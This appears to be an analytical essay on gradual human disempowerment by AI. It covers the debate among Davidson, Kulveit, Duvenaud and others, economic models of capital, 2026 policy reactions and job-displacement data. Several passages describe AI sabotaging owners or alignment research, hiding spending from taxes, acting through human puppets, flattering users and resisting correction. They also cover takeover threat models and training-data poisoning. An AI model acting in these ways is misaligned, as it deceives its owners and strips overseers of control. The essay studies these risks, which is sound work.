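Davidson accepts that wages will disappear. But some people will still own companies and computers, and unless AI earns income itself, all income will go to those owners. They don't have to understand the new economy, because superhuman AI can invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients today, provided the AI doesn't sabotage them.

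Davidson doubts that AI systems would become richer than people even if they earned wages. Developers can quickly add chips and run more copies of an AI, so competition between copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Duvenaud is less confident, because some companies earn more than their costs for a long time thanks to their size or networks, and AI systems might do the same. AI systems could also organise themselves like companies and disguise their own consumption as business spending, which would make them hard to tax.

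Competition doesn't obviously force people to give up ownership. Someone who lets AI run a company without supervision can move as fast as a rival and still own the company. Davidson thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could even be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

He agrees that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they didn't need. But he estimates that only dozens of people control the dominant governments and AI companies. Like the critic who replied to Kulveit and colleagues on LessWrong, he thinks these leaders would listen to warnings from truthful AI if alignment were solved.

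Davidson guesses that extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is about ten times more likely than a future in which alignment is solved but all humans still lose power. He wrote his notes on the paper after a couple of days with it and calls them very rough.

### Wages and ownership when AI can do all work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models Davidson's starting point, an economy in which computers can do any job if they have enough computing power. Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because computing power used to replace a worker can't be used for anything else. But a worker can't earn more than it would cost to replace them, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing.

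Let H be the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work and Q the computing power of all machines. Labour's share of income is then at most

H / (Q + H).

The low end of Restrepo's range for a human brain is 10^16 calculations per second, so replicating 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^25 calculations per second. Labour's share of income would be at most 1% once machines had 99 times that much computing power, which is about eight million times today's total of 10^21. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach that level in 23 years without a sudden jump.

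Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if labour and computing power were the only scarce resources. If wages fell below that level, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI. The proof fails if workers also need land or energy, because they would have to compete with machines for it. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both, whereas Duvenaud's route to extinction depends on both becoming scarce.

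If nearly all income goes to owners of capital, how it is shared depends on who owns the capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. Today, investment partly corrects inequality because new machines need workers, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Once machines can work alone, this correction stops. Trammell and Patel expect almost all wealth to end up with people who start out rich, save most of their income and invest for the long run.

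They think only a heavy, worldwide tax on capital could prevent this, and that it would be hard to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Davidson's remark that people can easily tax AI income therefore assumes some cooperation between governments, which fast growth would make harder.

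The choice of tax matters too. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect chips and robots to limit growth once AI can do everything, because software can spread to whatever hardware exists. Almost all income would then go to the owners of hardware, and a tax on the use of AI models would eventually raise very little. They favour taxing physical capital to pay everyone an income, or giving everyone an unsellable share of the capital.

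Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems control capital themselves. Companies might grant them this control to gain market share, or the systems might act through human "puppets". Even if the systems respected human property, the part of the economy they controlled would grow faster, and the human share of the economy would shrink towards zero. Inequality among people might fall again, but only because the boom would be happening in the part controlled by AI.

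*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues that most economic models of this kind are irrelevant or misleading, because they change a few facts about the economy and leave its basic structure alone. An economist commenting on the essay largely agreed, and said journals prefer small modifications of familiar models. The essay's criticism is a good reason for caution about Davidson's conclusion, since we can't use a model that assumes property rights to learn whether they would survive.

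### How a small share outside human control could grow

Suppose that people own 99% of the world's capital and nobody controls the remaining 1%, perhaps because it belongs to companies whose AI managers answer to no one. All capital earns the same return. The uncontrolled companies reinvest everything, while people spend a fraction c of their capital each year. After t years, the ratio of uncontrolled to human capital is

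(1/99) × e^(ct).

Both sides earn the same return, so it cancels out. The two sides are equal after ln(99)/c years, or about 4.6/c. The table gives this time for two rates of spending and shows what happens when other assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Years until uncontrolled capital equals human capital |
|---|---|
| People spend 3% of their capital a year | 153 |
| People spend 30% a year | 15 |
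| People spend 3%, and uncontrolled capital earns 5 percentage points more | 57 |
| People spend 3%, and governments take 3% of uncontrolled capital a year | Never |
| Uncontrolled capital starts at zero | Never |
| It starts at zero, but people spend 3% and lose control of another 0.1% of their capital a year | 112 |

People could lose half of the world's capital without becoming poor. If they earned a 10% annual return and spent 3% of their wealth a year, they would be about 45,000 times richer after 153 years. If they spent 30% a year instead, they would lose 95% of their wealth in 15 years. Few owners would spend that much at a 10% return, but they might at 40%. Rapid growth could therefore shorten the time it takes people to lose half of the world's capital, but only by encouraging them to spend more.

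The disagreement between Davidson and his critics is largely about the last two rows. If people own everything and lose nothing, AI gains no advantage by saving more. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people would not stay in control of a competitive AI economy by default, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Kulveit relies on this essay for the claim that it is hard to own a fixed share of a radically changing economy. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and he expects AI systems to know more about the value of this new capital than human investors do. Someone who owned every stable in 1900 would have had little stake in transport by 1950 unless they had invested in cars in time.

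Davidson answered that an aligned AI would invest in cars for its owner. Duvenaud replied that good advice isn't always enough, because at the time most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. But another participant pointed out that the law restricts AI systems at least as much. Such rules help rich investors pull ahead of everyone else, but they don't explain why AI would pull ahead of rich investors.

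The same arithmetic applies to capital owned by people. If one family owned 1% of the world's capital and reinvested everything, it would own half after 153 years. Concentration of power among people is therefore easier to explain than a loss of human ownership, because some people already own a lot and save most of their income, while it is less clear how capital would pass out of human ownership.

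### Whether a middling level of alignment would last

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Such AI would do well on whatever people can check but neglect what people really want, as in Christiano's story about measurable goals. People would keep using it because it was useful.

He doubts that this state would last. While AI was displacing people over several years, companies could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If those systems were fairly well aligned, each generation would improve the alignment of the next, as in MacAskill's plan. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research, and the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

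A toy model shows how intermediate outcomes could disappear. Suppose each generation's fault rate is ten times the square of the previous generation's. A rate of 5% falls to 2.5%, then 0.6%, then 0.04%. A rate of 20% rises to 40% and then reaches 100%. Between 0% and 100%, only a rate of exactly 10% stays the same.

This result depends on companies using the solutions they find. Krueger expects safety measures to reduce performance so much that competition would stop companies from using them. Davidson also concedes that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex. If such pressures added 2 percentage points to the fault rate in every generation of the toy model, a rate that started at 5% would settle at about 2.8%. A middling level of alignment can therefore last if something keeps creating new faults.

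Anthropic's incidents of 2026 look more like this middle case than either extreme, because the models acted recklessly but showed no sign of seeking power, and newer models behaved better, though the problem remained. However, Anthropic did not have millions of superintelligent researchers to work on the problem, so its experience is weak evidence about what such researchers could achieve.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting the leading companies' models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and many come to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own aims. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a little of the value they produce and divert more than 99% to projects that are worthless to people. Leaders have only weak selfish reasons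 to stop this, because it doesn't threaten their lives. Davidson found the story coherent but thought such a large change in culture was unlikely.

### Whom aligned AI would serve

Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI is aligned, in the sense that it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. AI that served a company or government could still fail the people nominally in charge, because he thinks leaders often serve their institution more than they control it. If a government's AI serves the state, human leaders may end up approving whatever the AI decides. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that change.

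His example of power that survives only in name is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could strongly influence customs duties and spend the money, but the present king can do neither. Owners of capital could likewise receive income on paper but have little influence over how anyone earns or uses it.

One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The reader thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. The kings' power also passed to other people, so their example shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, but not that an institution can escape everyone's control.

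Kulveit is more convincing when he says that people would depend more on the state even if they lived on their own capital, because property rights need a government to enforce them. If nobody could live on wages, a single confiscation could ruin people permanently.

Davidson also disagrees with Kulveit and Duvenaud about whether wealth would protect people's influence over culture. Davidson thinks rich consumers would get the culture they want. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what they want, and notes that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can influence billionaires. Davidson answers that people would own the AI that produces culture, but Duvenaud expects many of those owners to be shareholders in companies that compete for clicks.

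Davidson still asks why a state's AI would neglect the state's purpose of protecting its people, and why officials wouldn't correct the AI if it did. Kulveit's account of institutions makes some drift from that purpose plausible, but it doesn't explain why every powerful person would fail to stop it.

### Whether good advice would be enough

Duvenaud answers that even perfectly aligned personal advisers might not solve collective-action problems, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is bad for all of them. Suppose two companies can each supervise their AI or let it run freely, with these invented profits.

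| | Company B supervises | Company B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A supervises** | 10 each | A gets 2, B gets 15 |
| **Company A doesn't** | A gets 15, B gets 2 | 6 each |

An honest adviser would tell each company that it will earn more without supervision, whatever the other does. If both follow this advice, they get 6 instead of 10.

Davidson points out that the leading companies and states would face each other repeatedly. If a company stops supervising its AI and its rival then does the same, the first company gains 5 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, so by the end of the third year it is worse off overall. He thinks the leaders could probably cooperate, since there would be few of them and AI could help them negotiate. This works only if the contest continues, and if a profit of 2 would bankrupt a company, its rival could win permanently in the first year.

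Duvenaud is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to make threats they can't withdraw. Krueger adds that there is often no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. He also thinks leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. Anyone who refused would risk losing to those who accepted.

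Krueger illustrates the pressure with two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. He predicts that Team A will win and that its people will no longer be in control.

A critic replied that if alignment is solved, Team B's AI can seek power in exactly the same way and still let people decide in the end how to use that power. If alignment isn't solved, the restriction puts Team B at a disadvantage. In the critic's example, Team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and its safety work takes one month and has a 50% chance of success. Team B then has a 1/3 chance of winning and about a 17% chance of winning safely (1/3 × 1/2), compared with 50% if it had no safety work to do.

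In the critic's calculation, Team B makes a single sacrifice for safety. Krueger expects the sacrifices to continue, because every new system would offer another chance to trade safety for speed. He also thinks that checking whether an AI is trustworthy would take a lot of resources, even if it was. His argument is therefore strongest if alignment is possible but requires large sacrifices. That is a weaker assumption than misaligned AI, but it is still far from the easy and reliable alignment that Davidson imagines when he asks how leaders could lose control.

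### Whether rule by a few would be an existential catastrophe

Even if Davidson's objection is right, most people would be powerless. He accepts that markets, culture and politics could concentrate power even if nobody set out to seize it, and he considers this mechanism new and important. Whether the result would be an existential catastrophe depends on how the rulers treat everyone else, whether anyone can remove them, and what must be lost for an outcome to count as one.

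One participant on LessWrong argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone else, provided that AI still obeyed him and he led a rich life. Another reader found this disgusting. Under Ord's definition, a permanent tyranny of this kind could count as an unrecoverable dystopia even with a human in charge. A definition that excludes such a tyranny would treat continued human control as enough to avoid catastrophe, even if almost everyone who now shares that control were killed.

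If owners of capital stayed in control and everyone else lived comfortably, whether that counted as a catastrophe would depend, again, on how much one values self-government. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the universe's resources. Everyone else might still live very well, as in a richer and more unequal Norway. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that a static society with a "locked-in ruling caste" would give ordinary people no chance to change the world.

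Some people would accept all humans losing control more readily than a few humans ruling the rest. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compared people to 18th-century aristocrats, who might have delayed the Industrial Revolution to protect their position. The reader argued that a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems is much less troubling if they deserve a say over the future as much as human children do. This argument doesn't apply to AI systems that have no experiences or that pursue nothing of value.

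If owners of capital stayed in control, it would be easier to explain why the outcome was permanent than it is in Kasirzadeh's collapse, because the rulers would defend their position. In the past, heirs squandered fortunes, wars destroyed them, and dictators eventually died. Trammell and Patel note that AI could weaken all of these checks by enforcing the wishes of dead owners, making the world more stable and extending lives.

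Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive. They suggest that even if nobody needed ordinary people's work, they might keep some leverage because they could cause destruction. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that this would give states a reason to treat free populations as a danger, and that a state run by machines would have less to fear from weapons that mainly kill people.

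The process might not end with rule by a few. The rulers would depend on AI for their wealth and protection, and some might accept the bargain that Krueger describes. A ruling group with a 1% chance each year of losing control to its AI would have a 63% chance of losing it within a century, and by then nobody else might be able to take it back.

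## Whether people would notice displacement and reverse it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that work on the problem can wait because a slow loss of control leaves people time to respond. People have to prepare in advance for an AI takeover or a coup, because it may become obvious only when it is too late to stop, and powerful people or machines would fight anyone who tried. Displacement would instead take years and happen in plain view. People would understand it much better once it was under way, and they could use powerful AI to respond. They would also all have a strong reason to stop it if it threatened everyone.

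Davidson is probably right that people's understanding would improve, but their power to act on it might shrink at the same time. Suppose the will to reverse displacement grows with d, the share of jobs that AI has taken, while the power to reverse it depends on 1 − d, the share that people still do. If the pressure for reversal is d × (1 − d), and AI takes over 5% of all jobs each year, the pressure rises until AI has taken half of the jobs and then falls.

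| Year | Share of jobs AI has taken | Pressure for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 14 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.09 |

If reversing displacement takes a pressure of 0.20, people can do it only while AI does between 28% and 72% of jobs, a period of about nine years. If AI takes over jobs ten times as fast, they have less than eleven months, even without a jump in capability. If better policing raises the necessary pressure above 0.25, they can never reverse it. The model is crude, because people without jobs can still vote, and people with jobs may object before they lose them. But it illustrates the danger of waiting for clear evidence. *Position* recommends taxing AI early for the same reason.

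### Jedlička's criticism of gradual scenarios

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to resist. In his August 2026 paper, he objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse, while real societies also have feedback that reduces it. For example, layoffs might lead to protests, and the protests to a law that slows further layoffs. He blames the omission on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

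The scenarios don't account for people reacting to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If the public thinks AI caused a wave of layoffs, it may turn against AI even if the real cause was bad management. A backlash could therefore start before AI had displaced many people, or never start if people blamed the displacement on a recession or foreign competition.

Such beliefs affect history when people organise around them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise, since many are highly skilled professionals. He sees early resistance in hunger strikes, strikes in the creative industries, and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. But he also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists"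 whose income depends on AI and who would defend it. Much of the struggle over displacement would then be between groups of people.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and the public debate about it, and the United States has relied on voluntary rules. This would make people less likely to lose control everywhere.

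Psychological reactions could help or hinder resistance. According to reactance theory, people who feel that a freedom is threatened try to restore it, so a controlling AI might provoke a revolt. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak within days of meeting them. Children who grew up with AI companions might later campaign on the AIs' behalf.

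Jedlička makes a good case that displacement would cause conflict, but conflict doesn't always lead to reversal. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and factories and farms went on to mechanise. He is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to protect people through the state or culture and argue that these could fail, though he is right that they say much less about organised opposition. He doesn't estimate how strong any of his mechanisms are, and he warns that societies may have escaped earlier technological traps by luck.

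### Jedlička's social singularity

Jedlička thinks society could change before AI crosses the threshold that people who write about a "technological singularity" usually expect to come first. In a "social singularity", people act as though the threshold were imminent or inevitable, and their reaction is strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. Ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify.

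A social singularity is an abrupt change in what people do about AI, rather than in what AI can do, so it could happen while AI improves at its usual rate. Public opinion could also shift smoothly beforehand. For example, support for a ban on advanced AI might rise slowly from 40% to 49% without any effect, and then lead to a change in the law when it passed 50%.

A social singularity would not necessarily make people safer. Jedlička says people might respond to their expectations by speeding AI up as well as by restraining it. If a government crushed an uprising against AI, that might strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also notes that revolutions are hard to predict, even for participants. The possibility of a social singularity is therefore a good reason to doubt that displacement would proceed smoothly, but nobody can count on one happening in time or having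 the right effect.

### Why reversal might fail

People can notice displacement and dislike it, but competition can still force them to take part in it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* gives the example of a hammer company boss who doesn't want to lay anyone off, but has to buy robots once a competitor uses them to make cheaper hammers.

Countries face similar pressure. If two economies start at the same size, and one automates freely and grows by 10% a year while the other protects human workers and grows by 3%, the first will be about seven times as large after thirty years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could end up in the countries where people have the least influence. They see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more reason companies have to evade it.

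An international agreement could remove this pressure, but each side would have to trust the other. Davidson raises a difficulty with this while making the best case for the view he is criticising. To check that another country's AI will keep a promise, a country would need its own AI to inspect the other's code and training data. The second country would fear that the inspecting AI was a spy and want to inspect it first, and the first country would object for the same reason.

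Dependence on AI also builds up. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning a skill, and companies to stop teaching it, as soon as they think AI will take it over. If a profession stops training newcomers, and its members are spread evenly over a forty-year career, half will retire within twenty years. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that when an AI system fails there may be nobody left who can fix it. She recommends "strategic friction", which requires people to do part of the work at set points. This would preserve some skills but slow a company down, so it is unlikely to last unless competitors do the same.

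Revolution has historically been the last resort of people whose government ignored them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička complains that they use this assumption to set aside the possibility of serious conflict. People might revolt, or elect someone else, before the government has machines it can rely on to suppress a revolt.

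People who have lost their jobs also lack the leverage that earlier labour movements had. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, the studios still needed them to write. A writer whom AI has replaced has no work to withhold. The strike is encouraging evidence about what workers can do early on, but it doesn't show they could do the same later.

Kulveit thinks that even experts tend to avoid the problem. In his 2025 essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he writes that when he tells them the economy may stop serving people, they answer that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he says the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that democracy will keep it in check, although AI could also reshape the culture on which democracy depends. He compares this to a shell game, in which a swindler keeps moving a pea from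 one shell to another. He also describes a "flinch", in which people who reason clearly about other dangers from AI become vague or change the subject when this one comes up.

Kulveit's observations come from his own conversations, so they are weak evidence about how the public would behave. Expecting the state to correct the economy can also be reasonable, unless the state weakens too.

He also hears that future AI will solve the problem, which is part of Davidson's answer. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant joked about a citizen asking a well-behaved AI whether people were losing power. The AI says they are, and that only a massive reform of government would help. But it can't advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal, so it offers mental health tips instead. An AI that always defers to existing institutions might be good at diagnosing their faults but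 of little use to people trying to change them.

### How people reacted in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that automated AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

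Amodei had already called for stronger laws. In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Anthropic's proposals of the same name would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and were sure to bring accusations that the company wanted to protect its dominance.

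In September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and the leaders of other large companies joined him (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the government have the power to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

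In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

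Other decisions changed what companies and users did. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

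| Reaction in 2026 | Effect on the development or use of AI |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None directly; it was a request to the government |
| Amodei's proposals | None directly; they would need new laws or agreement between companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; it is still a bill |
| Trump and Xi's talks | None known |
| Export controls and official concern about GPT-5.6 | Suspended two models for weeks, and delayed and restricted a third |
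| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Stopped some training for days or weeks |
| School bans | Restrict students' use of AI in two districts |

The export controls show that a government can restrict powerful AI quickly when it wants to. But most of these measures were temporary, and the calls for a slowdown haven't visibly slowed the leading companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November.

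Most of the reactions also concerned hacking, loss of control or a rapid acceleration of AI research. None of the measures in the table limits how many workers a company may replace. The school bans come closest to addressing displacement, because they could help children learn skills they might otherwise leave to AI.

Sudden dangers may be easier to respond to because they produce alarming events. The AI company employees' letter calling for a slowdown appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident raised long-term questions about the pace of development. A company that replaces its accountants over five years may never cause a comparable shock. Slow displacement would give people more time, as Davidson says, but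 perhaps fewer events that made them feel they had to act.

The events of 2026 fit part of Jedlička's account. The signatories were reacting to an acceleration they expected, so anticipation alone can make people act. But they were mostly well-paid insiders, not the displaced workers he expects to rebel, and they haven't redirected AI development enough to count as a social singularity. A weak response to early displacement also doesn't prove that people would accept much more of it.

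### What a point of no return would require

Sienicki and Sienicki define a point of no return as the point at which people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In a slow process, this need not happen on any particular day. Strikes might stop working first, then courts might lose the power to enforce their rulings, while people might still be able to run essential services for another twenty years.

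Having several ways to reverse displacement helps less if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of disappearing by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four disappear is about 24%. If they all rely on one company's AI, and survive or disappear together depending on what that company does, the chance is 70%.

Reversing displacement might also be possible but too harmful for people to choose. A determined government could switch off AI if doing so would reduce the country's food supply by 5%. If the reduction would be 80%, people would still be able to switch it off but would be very unlikely to do so. GideonF would not call this loss of power permanent, but it might be permanent by Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter definition.

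The loss would also have to be worldwide, or at least extend to every country able to help the others. If countries adopt AI at different speeds, as Jedlička expects, some could keep people in charge long after others had stopped. But a country whose economy is one-seventh the size of its rival's may not stay independent. Different speeds of adoption would delay a global point of no return, but would prevent one only if the countries that held back could defend themselves.

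Something would then have to keep people from recovering. Lost skills are a serious obstacle, but people can relearn them over a generation if they have food, books and the freedom to try. A machine police force that obeys a small group, or AI systems that resist correction, could stop them indefinitely. Gradual displacement can therefore become irreversible without any jump in capability, but the most convincing scenarios end with someone or something that can hold on to power by force. Those scenarios involve power concentration or misalignment, the two dangers on which Davidson thinks the argument depends.

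People could make such an ending less likely while they still have leverage. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some capital, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. They would have an income without a new government payment every year. A later government could still repeal the law or seize the capital, so the plan would reduce people's dependence on the state without ending it.

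Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would show a trend but not how close people were to being unable to reverse it. Governments and companies could test that more directly by switching off an AI system for a day, with backups ready, and seeing whether people can still do its work.

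## How far AI has displaced people so far

AI can displace people by taking their jobs, by making decisions they delegate to it, or by reducing their influence, so that what they want makes less difference to what happens. These have to be assessed separately, because someone can lose a job to AI and keep all their political rights, or keep the job but approve whatever the software recommends. Governments count jobs every month. Researchers have measured one kind of delegation on a large scale, but they have only begun to work out how to measure influence.

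### Lost jobs

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate in November was 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, but they had added about 70,000 a month over the year so far. New claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*.

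The unemployment rate can understate displacement because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* notes that the American labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year. But economists cite retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons, and the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November. If AI had pushed large numbers of people out of the labour force against their will, that number should have risen.

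Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in October, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). At these rates, companies attribute roughly 0.3% of layoffs to AI.

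This count misses jobs that companies leave unfilled. It may also include jobs that AI didn't take, since a company can cut staff to pay for AI, or blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that a similar count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then jumped to 20,992 in November. AI's ability to replace workers can't have fallen and risen like that, so the figures probably depend on a few large announcements and on the reasons employers choose to give.

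Goldman also estimates that construction work connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the broader trend in construction. This estimate and the layoff count cover different periods, the layoff count is incomplete, and the construction jobs last only until the data centres open, so the difference of 111,000 does not show that AI has created that many jobs. Once open, the data centres will run more AI, which could displace more people.

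Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* estimates AI's wider effect on employment by combining a score for how far AI could displace workers with an index of how far it could help them. By this estimate, AI was eliminating about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing people and adding about 9,000 by making others more productive, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). The net loss of 16,000 a month comes to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the labour force. This method can go wrong if something else, such as high interest rates, hurts the same occupations.

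Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published on 1 December by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't use it. Only 9% of the AI users that had cut staff said AI played an important part. However, comparing the two groups could hide job losses caused by AI. Thriving firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and a firm without AI may have to cut staff because it is losing customers to a competitor that has it.

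Averages also hide large changes in particular jobs. In September, Goldman estimated that employment grew only 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly in an occupation with 10% exposure to AI, but that American call centres employed 39% fewer people than their earlier trend implied.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

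Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

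To isolate AI's effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers with experienced ones in the same occupations. A slump in the software industry, for example, should have hurt experienced programmers too, but they show no comparable gap. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, or account for interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks. Where people mostly use Claude to help them work, employment held steady or grew. Young workers may be more affected because AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from years of practice.

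Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap shrinks to 9 points. With all their controls, it is 8 points and could be due to chance. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect if AI is good at exactly the work graduates do. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The researchers present their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

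The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations haven't become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, so Goldman's count of layoffs would miss almost all of this change. Reduced hiring would also be harder for the public to see than layoffs, because company announcements don't include graduates who never got an interview.

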